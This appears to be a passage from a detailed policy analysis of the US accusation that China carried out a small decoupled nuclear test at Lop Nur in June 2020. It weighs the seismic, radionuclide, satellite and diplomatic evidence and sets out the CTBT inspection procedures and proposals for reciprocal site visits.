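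That result is impressive for one site, but it is weaker evidence about small explosions at Lop Nur. The sample was small and included only explosions with magnitudes above 4, not the weaker ones that are hardest to identify. Kitov and Rozhkov also warn that the result does not automatically apply to ordinary earthquakes in the same area. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, similarly cautions that natural earthquakes can produce explosion-like ratios, particularly when only one good station has recorded them.

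The event that the United States calls a Chinese test had a magnitude of about 2.75, so it shook the ground roughly a hundred times less than the 2022 earthquake did. For an event that small, analysts may have only a P/S ratio from one or two stations, without the estimates of depth and source motion that made the 2022 case clear.

### Muffled explosions

A state can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the explosion in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. The space around the device reduces the pressure on the rock, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The strongest effect on record was in salt, where decoupling reduced the apparent yield by a factor of about 70. Liang, citing the 2012 National Academies report, gives a factor of 20 to 40 for other rock.

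The lower range is more relevant to Lop Nur, where China tested in granite and other rock. A decoupled 500-ton explosion there would look like an ordinary explosion of about 12 to 25 tons, compared with about 7 tons in salt.

Experts disagree about how serious this problem is. In 2002 the National Academies concluded that decoupling would be difficult and would carry a significant risk of detection except at very low yields. Their 2012 report adds that a tester could not be sure how much muffling to expect. Kitov, however, writes that the network's threshold is too high to catch a decoupled explosion of weapon size. For a test of a few hundred tons, the thresholds around Lop Nur support Kitov. The IDC's routine bulletin would probably miss the signal, and a nearby array might record it without showing clearly what it was.

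Decoupling also makes it harder to estimate a detected explosion's yield. A faint signal might come from a tiny ordinary explosion or a larger decoupled one, and analysts cannot tell which from its magnitude alone.

The United States is trying to improve its data on small underground explosions. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused on detecting decoupled explosions, "the type of test" that it accuses China of conducting. Researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and the weather. They also added radioactive tracers and took samples to track them.

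The explosion belongs to a series of seven experiments, none of which uses special nuclear material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that could fuel a bomb. In October 2023, researchers detonated 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosive in the first large explosion of the series, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They vary the size and shape of the underground chamber to see how the signals change. Since they know exactly what they set off, they can check whether their models predict the right signals and correct the models if they don't.

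NNSA has called the 2026 experiment a success but has not published the explosion's size or any findings. The results should eventually help analysts interpret faint signals, but they will need adjusting for China because rock in Nevada carries seismic waves less well than rock at Lop Nur. The experiment cannot show what happened in 2020.

### What radioactive gas can add

If the seismic data are ambiguous, radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear. Fission produces several forms of this gas, which hardly reacts with anything and can escape through cracks in the rock. Some may leak out at once, and more may seep out over weeks or months as changes in air pressure draw it to the surface.

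The National Research Council estimates that prompt leaks from at least half of underground tests of about one kiloton or more may release enough xenon for the CTBTO's stations to detect, even if the testers are experienced. The CTBTO calculated that if a tenth of the xenon from a one-kiloton test escaped at once, a network of 39 gas-monitoring stations would have an 88 per cent chance, on average worldwide, of detecting it within 14 days. The chance would be lower for a smaller test, because a 250-ton explosion produces only about a quarter as much xenon.

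Decoupling muffles an explosion's seismic signal but may make it more likely to leak radioactive gas, which is evidence of a test. In an ordinary test, the shock heats the surrounding rock, which helps keep the gas in. A decoupled explosion lacks most of that heating.

Xenon can also come from nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes, so analysts compare the proportions of its different forms, which can indicate the source and the approximate time of release. They then use weather models to work out where the air came from. A seismic signal gives them a place and time to check. If the xenon fits both, the two kinds of evidence together make a much stronger case for a nuclear test than either does alone.

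Finding no xenon is weak evidence that no test took place, because the gas may have stayed underground or the wind may have carried it past the stations. No one reported traces from North Korea's 2009 test, for example. Xenon also becomes harder to detect with time. Xenon-133, one of the most useful forms, has a half-life of about five days, so only about 14 per cent of it remains after two weeks and less than 2 per cent after a month.

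The United States can send aircraft to sample a suspected plume instead of waiting for the plume to reach a fixed station, although secrecy may limit what the country can share. Inspectors on the ground could also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the soil. Its half-life of 35 days would give them more time than xenon-133 would, but they would need access to the site while enough of the gas remained.

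## The US allegations about Lop Nur and the evidence

The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Its public case rests almost entirely on a weak seismic signal that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded that day at 09:18 UTC (17:18 in Beijing). US officials say the signal came from a nuclear explosion that China had muffled. Independent seismologists say it could have come from an explosion or a small earthquake, and nobody has published evidence that it was nuclear.

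### How the charge hardened

For years the State Department expressed only "concerns" about Chinese testing. In its 2019 report, the department suspected China of tests or experiments but, as Liang notes, did not conclude that China had violated the test ban. The 2020 report added the excavations, containment chambers and possible year-round use of Lop Nur. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the department had offered little evidence.

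The Biden administration dropped part of this charge, and the second Trump administration at first said even less. Its April 2025 compliance report repeated an accusation against Russia but did not mention Chinese nuclear testing, according to TWZ, a defence news site.

In December 2023 The New York Times published imagery specialist Renny Babiarz's analysis of satellite images, which showed that China had resumed drilling and construction at Lop Nur. Other images show three new tunnels and drill rigs 30 metres tall, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Babiarz told the magazine that two recent shafts were "most likely" for nuclear explosions. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, points out that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites. The images are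 better evidence that China wants to be able to test than that it tested in 2020.

The United States made its direct accusation on 6 February 2026, the day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States was "aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He also said that China was preparing tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", according to the official text (DiNanno, 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020, and did not state its yield. He offered no evidence, but KRDO reported that a former senior official had told CNN the information on the 2020 test had been declassified.

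Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw declined to answer when an NPR reporter asked whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

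Six days later, in Geneva, Yeaw called the event only a "probable explosion". He said he based this on comparing the signal with those of past explosions and earthquakes. He added that the explosive had gone off all at once, whereas charges in a mining blast usually fire in sequence. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, he also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. He may have chosen the word "probable" just to be more diplomatic, but it better reflects what a signal this weak can support.

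American newspapers and broadcasters then reported wider claims from unnamed officials. According to ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026), CNN's sources linked the 2020 test to an effort to transform China's arsenal. The Washington Post reported on 9 March that US intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years, according to a summary by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. US officials have so far given a date for only one of these tests.

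An official yield estimate of 10 tons emerged later. SWP attributed the figure to the State Department in August, and US officials described a 10-ton explosion to The Wall Street Journal in September. Yeaw repeated the accusation on 8 October at a US event at the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association, the US mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced the event. By then the administration was using the disputed explosion to attack the treaty as well as China.

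### China's denials and the charge of a pretext

China first responded on 6 February, when its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke of "false narratives" about a Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the alleged test, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, denied the accusation outright, calling it "completely groundless". On 23 February Shen said that China had "never" done anything that violated the treaty. Chinese officials also denied the charge in private talks, according to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

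China has not publicly explained the signal or released its own recordings of it. SWP sees the lack of convincing counterarguments as a reason to take the accusation more seriously. This is a fairly weak reason, because China is secretive about its test site anyway. Still, China would have more reason to publish its recordings if they pointed to an earthquake than if they pointed to a nuclear test.

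Lin and Shen both said that the United States had invented the charge as a pretext for testing again. Statements by US officials give this some support. DiNanno made the accusation while explaining what President Trump had meant by testing "on an equal basis". Yeaw told his audience at the Hudson Institute to "look no further than China or Russia" for the standard that the United States would match. According to SWP, the American moratorium has a clause that lets the United States resume testing if another state tests, so the charge could also have legal uses. SWP adds that in Trump's first term, White House staff discussed nuclear testing as a way to force China into arms talks but rejected the idea as impractical.

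But Trump gave his order more than three months before the accusation, and the State Department had been raising concerns about Lop Nur since 2019. His energy secretary also said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026), a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds the link between the accusation and any American return to testing unclear. The administration clearly had a use for the charge, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but does not show that the charge is false.

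It is also unclear why the United States became so much more certain about an event that was almost six years old. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that analysts may have learned what a hidden test looks like from American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake safety group in California, guesses in a column that artificial intelligence has improved the analysis. Or the evidence may have changed little, and the new administration may have been more willing to make the accusation.

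### Where the signals came from

Makanchi, which recorded the 2020 event, is a primary station of the CTBTO's network about 725 kilometres north-west of Lop Nur. The Redwood Coast column puts the magnitudes of China's ten nuclear tests from 1990 to 1996 between 4.9 and 6.5, so even the weakest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

Outside analysts who searched public earthquake data in February found nothing at the test site. NPR reported that Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College saw no signature of an explosion there. Rodgers and Bermudez found only an event of magnitude 4.1, about 200 kilometres away, at 18:38 local time. This is almost certainly the event Kitov found in the bulletin of the IDC, the CTBTO's data centre, with a magnitude of 3.87 and a time of 10:38 UTC. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test and was much stronger, so it cannot be the event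 the United States means. These searches are weak evidence against the American claim, because public catalogues miss many events as small as magnitude 2.75.

The CTBTO's public account also changed in February. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone were not enough to assess the cause with confidence. Osugi calls the reason for the change unclear and suggests that the US government and the CTBTO may have been in contact.

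The two statements are compatible if Floyd's first was answering a claim about tests with yields of hundreds of tons, which the network would have been much more likely to identify. But the first statement sounded like a finding that no test had taken place, which the data did not support, so the second is the better guide. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that the CTBTO had been unable to substantiate the American allegations.

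The CTBTO also published rough locations for the two events, 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E, which are about 59 kilometres apart. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) places both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They are roughly 135 and 125 kilometres from the site's northern tunnels, which are near 41.7°N, 88.4°E. Yeaw had said the explosion was "right near" the Chinese facility, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*.

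If the CTBTO's coordinates were exact, they would rule out an explosion in the tunnels, but they come without a margin of error, and it is probably large. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, pointed out that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected the events, so nobody could locate them exactly. SWP writes that national monitoring stations also recorded the event and that it came from beneath the test site, but does not name the stations.

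The direction of the signals fits Lop Nur better than the distance does. Seen from Makanchi, both of the CTBTO's points lie within about three degrees of the direction of the tunnels, but 120 to 135 kilometres beyond them. A single station estimates distance from the delay between the P waves and the slower S waves. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4.8, every second of error in the delay shifts the estimated distance by 12 kilometres. The error would have to be ten or eleven seconds for a source at the tunnels to appear as far away as the CTBTO's points. That is a large error, but the S waves were weak, and those of two events 12 seconds apart would be easy to confuse. The test site is therefore a possible source, though the published coordinates count against it.

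### An explosion or an earthquake

The best public evidence for an explosion comes from NORSAR, which found a signal at 09:18 in its own analysis. According to Liang, NORSAR reported that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which "can be consistent with explosive sources". But an earthquake can look the same at a single station, so NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

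Yeaw's comparison with past explosions and earthquakes is the same kind of test, and it has a further weakness for an event this small. All the Chinese tests of the 1990s were far stronger than the disputed event, and a very weak explosion may produce a different ratio of P to S waves than a strong one, for example because the testers buried them at different depths. US officials do not appear to have published the ratios or explained how clearly the ratios separated explosions from earthquakes.

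Small earthquakes are also common. The National Research Council's counts imply about 370 seismic events a day above magnitude 2.75 worldwide, and some occur around Lop Nur. To show that the much larger 2022 event near the tunnels was natural, Gibbons and colleagues could measure its depth and the motion of the fault. Nobody has published such measurements for the 2020 event.

Even if the source was an explosion, ordinary explosions are common in the region. Kitov compared the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with the signals of 76 past events to look for similar events in an area about 750 kilometres across, with the test site near its centre. The search found 30 weak events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which Kitov takes as a hint that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. The disputed event, at 09:18, occurred within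 those hours.

Kitov did not publish a list of times, so readers cannot tell whether the event at 09:18 is one of the 30. The most active places were near the north-western and south-eastern corners of the area, well away from both the test site and the CTBTO's coordinates. The disputed event is therefore less likely to have been a routine blast from one of the busiest mines. Software also generated Kitov's list, and no analyst had checked it.

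The search was not well suited to finding a small test in the tunnels. Its templates came from the IDC's bulletin for 2003 onwards, so they did not include China's nuclear tests. Each template covers only a few kilometres around its original event, and there was roughly one for every 7,700 square kilometres. The software scored each possible event based on the stations that recorded it, so an event recorded only at Makanchi may not have scored high enough. Kitov ran the search without knowing the hour of the alleged test. A new search around 09:18 using templates from the nuclear tests would be much more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

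The second signal complicates every explanation. During the 27 busiest hours in Kitov's search, the software found a new event about every 80 minutes. At that rate, the chance of an unrelated event following within 12 seconds is about 1 in 400. Makanchi can record weaker events than those on Kitov's list, which would make a coincidence more likely. Still, the two events were probably connected. If so, they were probably closer together than the 59 kilometres between the CTBTO's coordinates.

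SWP interprets the two signals as a nuclear explosion followed by the collapse of the underground chamber, and says that this pattern fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining explosions. That interpretation is possible, but SWP goes too far in ruling out earthquakes, since Science notes that they can also produce closely spaced jolts. A muffled test that works as planned should not cause a collapse either, because the pressure on the chamber walls stays low. The chamber might collapse if the explosion was stronger or the rock weaker than the engineers expected. Yeaw described one explosion and did not explain the second signal in the remarks that have been reported.

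### The tunnels from above

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. China reportedly used this area for underground tests of less than 10 kilotons. They saw no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have noticed a lot of activity since 2020.

The images are weak evidence against a test. Workers could have dug the chamber and brought in the equipment before 26 March, or worked inside the tunnel during the following three months. An explosion with such a faint signal would probably leave no mark on the surface. China could also have used another part of the large site. The images make a big, hurried operation at these tunnels that spring less likely, but the United States has not alleged one.

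### How strong the explosion would have been

If the source was an explosion in close contact with hard rock, the usual formula for Lop Nur gives its yield *Y* in kilotons:

log₁₀(*Y*) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

That is 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons. The alternative factor of 1.0 gives 20 tons, and the American figure of 10 tons lies between the two. NORSAR's analysis gave 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi, and Dando told NPR the yield was perhaps tens of tons. The magnitude comes from very few readings, and an error of 0.3 either way would widen the range to 2 to 40 tons. These estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that there was an explosion.

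US officials say that China placed the device in a chamber to muffle it. If so, the true yield would have been higher than estimated. The table shows each estimate multiplied by the reduction factors in the 2012 National Academies report, which are 20 to 40 for hard rock and 70 for salt.

| Basis of the estimate | No muffling | Chamber in hard rock | Chamber in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with factor 0.75 | 5 tons | 110 to 220 tons | 380 tons |
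| US officials | 10 tons | 200 to 400 tons | 700 tons |
| Formula with factor 1.0 | 20 tons | 400 to 800 tons | 1,400 tons |

The larger figures are possible only with a well-made chamber. Kitov notes that a sphere muffles an explosion best, and that long, tunnel-like chambers muffled chemical explosions by a factor of only about 5 to 10. At that reduction, the American estimate of 10 tons would mean a true yield of 50 to 100 tons. Kitov also estimates that hiding one kiloton would take a chamber with a radius of about 20 metres. If the volume grows in proportion to the yield, hiding 200 to 400 tons would take a sphere between 23 and 30 metres across, and China would have had to dig out about 7,000 to 13,000 cubic metres of rock. The State Department reported large excavations at Lop Nur in 2020, but countries also dig tunnels for experiments that the treaty allows.

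The type of rock affects how much a chamber can hide. Rodgers and Bermudez write that Lop Nur suits muffled tests because it is built into a salt lake, while Liang writes that China carried out its tests there in granite or other types of rock. Both descriptions can be partly right, because Lop Nur is the name of both a dried-up salt lake and the test site. But the known tests took place in hard rock, and the northern tunnels are in that part of the site, so the lower reductions are the better guide. The figure for salt came from a thick salt dome, and Rodgers and Bermudez do not show that China has a comparable deposit at Lop Nur or has dug into one.

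SWP argues that the explosion must have been nuclear because its yield, assuming it was muffled, was 200 to 400 tons, and the chemical explosions in permitted weapon experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the American claim that this was a hidden nuclear test. Without muffling, conventional explosives could easily have produced the signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" would be enough. The American chemical explosion in Nevada in 2023 was larger than that.

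DiNanno used the figure of hundreds of tons for tests that China was supposedly preparing, not for the alleged test in 2020. The CTBTO mentioned hundreds of tons in its first statement only to describe what others had reported, and it has not published a yield for either event.

### What China might have gained

China has several motives for a very small test, which makes one more plausible. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest three: making warheads safer, improving their design, and learning to detect other countries' hidden tests. They also suggest that a test could have been an accident, in which China meant to run an experiment with no chain reaction or a negligible one, but the device released more energy than planned.

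SWP considers design work the most likely purpose, perhaps for small battlefield weapons that China could use in a war over Taiwan. It argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a safety test. An American safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, did unexpectedly release 500 tons. But a similar accident would be hard to reconcile with the claim that China was hiding the explosion in a large chamber, because a government that expected almost no yield would have had little reason to build one.

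Tests of between 100 tons and one kiloton would let a country try out better implosion designs and proof-test compact weapons, according to Liang's summary of the 2012 National Academies report. An unmuffled explosion of 5 or 10 tons would have taught China much less, with the same political risk if discovered. A larger, muffled test would therefore make more military sense, but no public measurement shows that any muffling took place.

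Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the American claim seriously because it fits the activity at Lop Nur and may rest on secret intelligence. He also told the Associated Press that proof of the alleged test would badly damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. Both points have some weight, because China has had good technical reasons to want more test data since 1996, but for most of that time there is no sign that it acted on them.

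### What other data could show

The public evidence indicates that one or two very small seismic events occurred in the Lop Nur region at 09:18 UTC, and the pattern of waves at one station looks somewhat more like an explosion than an earthquake. The evidence does not establish that the source was an explosion, that it was at the test site or that it was nuclear. A muffled nuclear test could have produced this signal, but so could several ordinary causes.

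Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces of the event. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence against a test this small. Science reports that officials have not revealed whether Constant Phoenix, the American air-sampling aircraft, found anything in 2020.

Other kinds of intelligence could also support the charge. *Science* mentions intercepted conversations among Chinese weapon scientists and pictures of a containment vessel before its installation. DiNanno's speech contains hints of such sources. He said that the Chinese military had concealed its tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments", and spoke of yields that China had "designated" for future tests. A seismometer can't record what Chinese officers believed or planned. Either the United States has documents, intercepts or informants, or officials inferred these intentions from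 the seismic signal and the construction work, which would make the accusation much weaker than it sounds.

Readers outside the US government cannot tell which it is. Intelligence agencies have real reasons to protect their sources. But *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

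The United States could strengthen its case without exposing a human source. If its agencies believe that China carried out a series of tests, it could publish the dates and times of the other suspected tests. Seismologists could then look for similar signals at those times, and several matches from the same place would be far more convincing than a single weak event. The United States could also publish the measurements behind Yeaw's comparison, which come from an international station whose data other governments already receive.

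China may be able to settle the matter more quickly. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, but outsiders cannot use most of the data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely" have recordings that could help. Readings from several sides would locate the source much more precisely and might show its depth. A source ten or more kilometres down, or far from any tunnel or shaft, would make the accusation untenable. If it was shallow and inside the test site, China would have to explain what had exploded there.

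## Inspections and site visits that could settle a dispute

Better seismic recordings would still not show whether the event of 22 June 2020 was nuclear. The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but none can take place until the treaty enters into force. Governments have therefore been discussing weaker substitutes, including visits to each other's laboratories and test sites.

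### From suspicion to search

Under the treaty (CTBTO 2023), governments should first try to clear up a suspicion by asking questions. A party that is asked must answer within 48 hours. The asking state can also go through the 51-member Executive Council, and it can demand a Council meeting if the answers don't satisfy it. The asking state may skip these steps if it explains why.

Once a party requests an inspection, short deadlines apply.

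| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The treaty organisation's head passes the request to the accused state |
| 72 hours after the organisation asks for an explanation | The accused state replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 72 hours after arrival | The search begins |
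| 25 days after the vote | The inspectors send the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after the vote | The search ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

An inspection request must give the time and place of the event with margins of error, a map of the area to search and all the data behind the suspicion. The data may come from the monitoring network or from a state's own technical sources, such as satellites, but an informant's report would probably not count. The United States has not published the measurements behind its charge against China, so a request would have forced it to show other governments more of its evidence.

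At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. China had wanted a threshold of 34. The accuser and the accused may join the debate without voting, according to the Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). The CTBTO lists ten Council seats for North America and Western Europe and seven for Eastern Europe. Even if all 17 supported an American request, it would need at least 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

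Once the Council approves an inspection, the accused state cannot refuse it, and the search continues past the progress report unless 26 Council members vote to stop it. If the Council decides that the accusing state abused the procedure, it can suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

### What inspectors may do

The search area must be a single block of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. At most 40 inspectors may be in the country at a time, except during drilling. None may come from the accusing or the accused state.

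The team starts with the least intrusive methods. In the first 25 days it may fly over the area, take photographs, measure radioactivity, collect samples of soil, water and gas, and set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. These small tremors occur as the rock around the blast settles, and can help inspectors find the site. If the search continues, the team may also use ground-penetrating radar, measurements of gravity and magnetism, and artificial seismic waves to look for underground chambers and broken rock. Drilling for radioactive samples needs the approval of at least 26 Council members.

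The accused state can restrict access to sensitive places and has the final say on where inspectors may go. When it restricts access, it must try to prove its compliance in another way, and it must not use these rights to hide a violation. It can also give the team recordings from its own seismic stations, which the team must take into account. These recordings might be the most useful part of the process for an innocent state, because an earthquake leaves nothing for inspectors to find, and a search that found nothing in such a large area would not prove that no test took place.

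The inspectors report facts and leave the judgement to the Council, as CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains. If a state fails to correct a violation, the parties can suspend its rights under the treaty. They can also recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations.

### Why none of this applies to 2020

A state can request an inspection, or be required to accept one, only if the treaty binds it, and the treaty binds no state yet. The Executive Council does not exist yet because the parties must first meet to elect it. They must also approve the inspectors and their equipment. The CTBTO has trained inspectors and practised searches, including one at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008, but it has no right to enter Lop Nur unless China invites it.

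Entry into force would probably not help with the 2020 event either. The treaty allows inspections only to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place "in violation of Article I", and Article I did not bind China in 2020. China could fairly argue that the procedure does not cover events before entry into force.

The limits on the search area would also have forced the United States to choose between the northern tunnels at Lop Nur and the CTBTO's rough locations for the two signals of 22 June. The tunnels are more than 100 kilometres from either location, and the two locations are 59 kilometres apart, too far for one search area to contain both. China would not have had to accept two inspections at once.

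Speed matters because the best evidence disappears quickly. *CTBT on-site inspections*, a technical paper, stresses that inspectors must deploy fast enough to catch aftershocks. If the treaty had been in force and the United States had requested an inspection a week after the event, the search would have begun by the sixteenth day. About 12 per cent of any xenon-133 and 73 per cent of any argon-37 would have remained. The table shows what a team could expect to find in December 2026, nearly six and a half years after the event, if there was a nuclear explosion.

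| Trace | Half-life | Share left | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks | None | Almost certainly over | Nothing now |
| Xenon-133 | 5 days | None | Nothing now |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | Less than one part in 100 billion billion | Nothing now |
| Ruthenium-106 | 1 year | About 1 per cent | A chain reaction long after 1996 |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 86 per cent | A chain reaction, but perhaps in an older test |
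| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | Nearly all | Work with plutonium, including permitted experiments |
| Chamber or broken rock | None | All, unless China has filled or cleared it | An explosion or excavation, but not a nuclear one |

Ruthenium-106 would be the most valuable of these. Only about a billionth of the amount produced by China's last acknowledged test, in 1996, remains, so a clear amount in the rock would point to a much more recent explosion. But an explosion of 10 tons splits only about half a gram of plutonium, and most of the products would lie deep underground, in or around the chamber. Inspectors would have to find the right place in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and then win a vote to drill. Most of that effort would be unnecessary if China let them into the right tunnel.

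An inspection now could therefore still prove that there was a nuclear test, but it would have great difficulty proving that there was none.

### Talks on closer monitoring

On 1 May 2026 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the P5 discuss ways to monitor nuclear testing, including "increasing the ability to detect tests of any yield". According to the Arms Control Association, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency suggested something similar in 2023. The three governments did not say publicly what equipment they had in mind. The obvious step would be to install seismometers at or near each test site.

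Such stations would be much better at detecting future tests. The National Research Council estimated that they could detect an unmuffled explosion as small as 1 to 6 tons at Lop Nur. The June 2020 signal was well above this limit, and nearby stations could locate a similar event accurately. But if China muffled the explosion in a hard-rock chamber, a test of somewhere between 20 and 240 tons might go undetected.

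New stations could help analysts reinterpret the signal of June 2020. Their data would let analysts identify small earthquakes and mining blasts around Lop Nur that Makanchi, the station in Kazakhstan, also records. Analysts could then check which kind of event the 2020 signal most resembles. They now have very few confirmed small events from the area to compare it with.

Seismometers would reveal the timing and size of construction blasts and permitted experiments with conventional explosives, but almost nothing about how a warhead works. China would give up more secrecy than the United States, which already allows stations closer to its own test site. If China has refused the same arrangement, as the US official Christopher Yeaw complained in February, its objection goes beyond protecting warhead designs and may extend to any regular outside monitoring of its test site.

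The P5 met in New York in the week of 5 October, but none of the five governments has described the talks. Several diplomatic observers called Yeaw's public presentation of the charge on 8 October "confrontational". The proposal depends on China, and pairing it with a public accusation gives China an easy reason not to cooperate.

### The confidential talks

The United States has also raised testing with China privately. In February, while Yeaw was in Geneva, *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a meeting was planned. The American broadcaster WTOP confirmed that his delegation met China's that week. In April, Yeaw said that the United States had given China, Russia and the other P5 states detailed proposals, including on nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats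 could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

On 24 September, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes the newspaper on "doubts over Beijing's compliance". President Trump had invited President Xi to the White House for that day.

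Private talks let the United States show China evidence that it would not publish, and let China offer an explanation without appearing to give in to pressure. But other governments could not check that explanation, and talks alone would not detect a future test. Talks are also easy to break off. Davenport notes that in July 2024 China ended earlier talks on nuclear risks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

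China's willingness to meet shows that it does not treat the subject as closed, though there is no sign that it has offered data in the talks to support its denials.

### The reported site visits

On 6 October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNA's summary of the report, says China first raised the idea in meetings that year. The officials had discussed the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary by the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency, adds that the United States was also willing to talk about test sites. Trump and Xi had not discussed the visits when they met in September.

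Three days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it could confirm the discussions and whether China was willing to exchange visits. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the reports did not match the facts, according to *中美是否将互访核设施* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The same day, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that China had not proposed reciprocal visits.

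The two denials leave open whether anyone discussed the idea, because the officials denied only making the proposal. Mao did not specify which part of the reports was wrong, nor did she rule out visits. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify its account, as the Guancha (观察者网) article *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) notes. Somebody probably raised the idea informally on the margins of P5 meetings, but it is unclear who did or how seriously they meant it. China had good reason to deny a proposal that could look like a response to the American charge.

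Laboratory visits would reveal very little about what happened in 2020. They might show what equipment each side uses for permitted experiments and help scientists agree on how to tell those experiments from nuclear tests. But laboratories hold warhead designs, so hosts would keep visitors away from the most important rooms. China might learn more from the American laboratories than the United States would from China's, because the American programme is older and has far more test data.

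Visits to test sites would be more useful. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest exchanges covering Lop Nur, the Nevada site and Russia's site at Novaya Zemlya. Visitors with radiation detectors could watch an announced experiment and check that it produced no self-sustaining chain reaction, but they could not rule out a secret experiment in another tunnel or at another time. In the 2020 dispute, samples might prove a lot if the visitors chose the tunnel, but walking through one chosen by China would prove almost nothing. China would risk revealing its new tunnels and shafts, and the United States would have to show its underground laboratory in Nevada.

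As a fallback, Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that governments allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. Giving up the zero-yield standard would make tests easier to monitor, but it would also permit roughly what the United States accuses China of doing in secret.

China has already shown foreigners a nuclear site, though not a sensitive one. In March 2026 it took ambassadors and other envoys from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, 观察者网 reports. Together with the denials in October, this suggests that China is willing to open sites when it can choose the place and occasion, but resists visits that would look like inspections.

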